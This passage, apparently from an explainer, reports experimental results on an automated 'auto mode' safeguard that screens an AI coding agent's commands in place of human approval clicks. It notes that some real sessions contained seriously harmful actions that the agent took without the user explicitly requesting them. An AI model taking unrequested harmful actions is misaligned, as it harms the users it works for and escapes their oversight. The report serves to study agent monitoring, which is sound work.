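Even so, auto mode did much better than people who were clicking through approval requests. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

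Auto mode replaces requests for permission, which can leave the user with more attention for questions about what they want, but it can't replace those questions. The developer who asked for pagination and got endless scrolling would get the same result in auto mode, because endless scrolling isn't dangerous.
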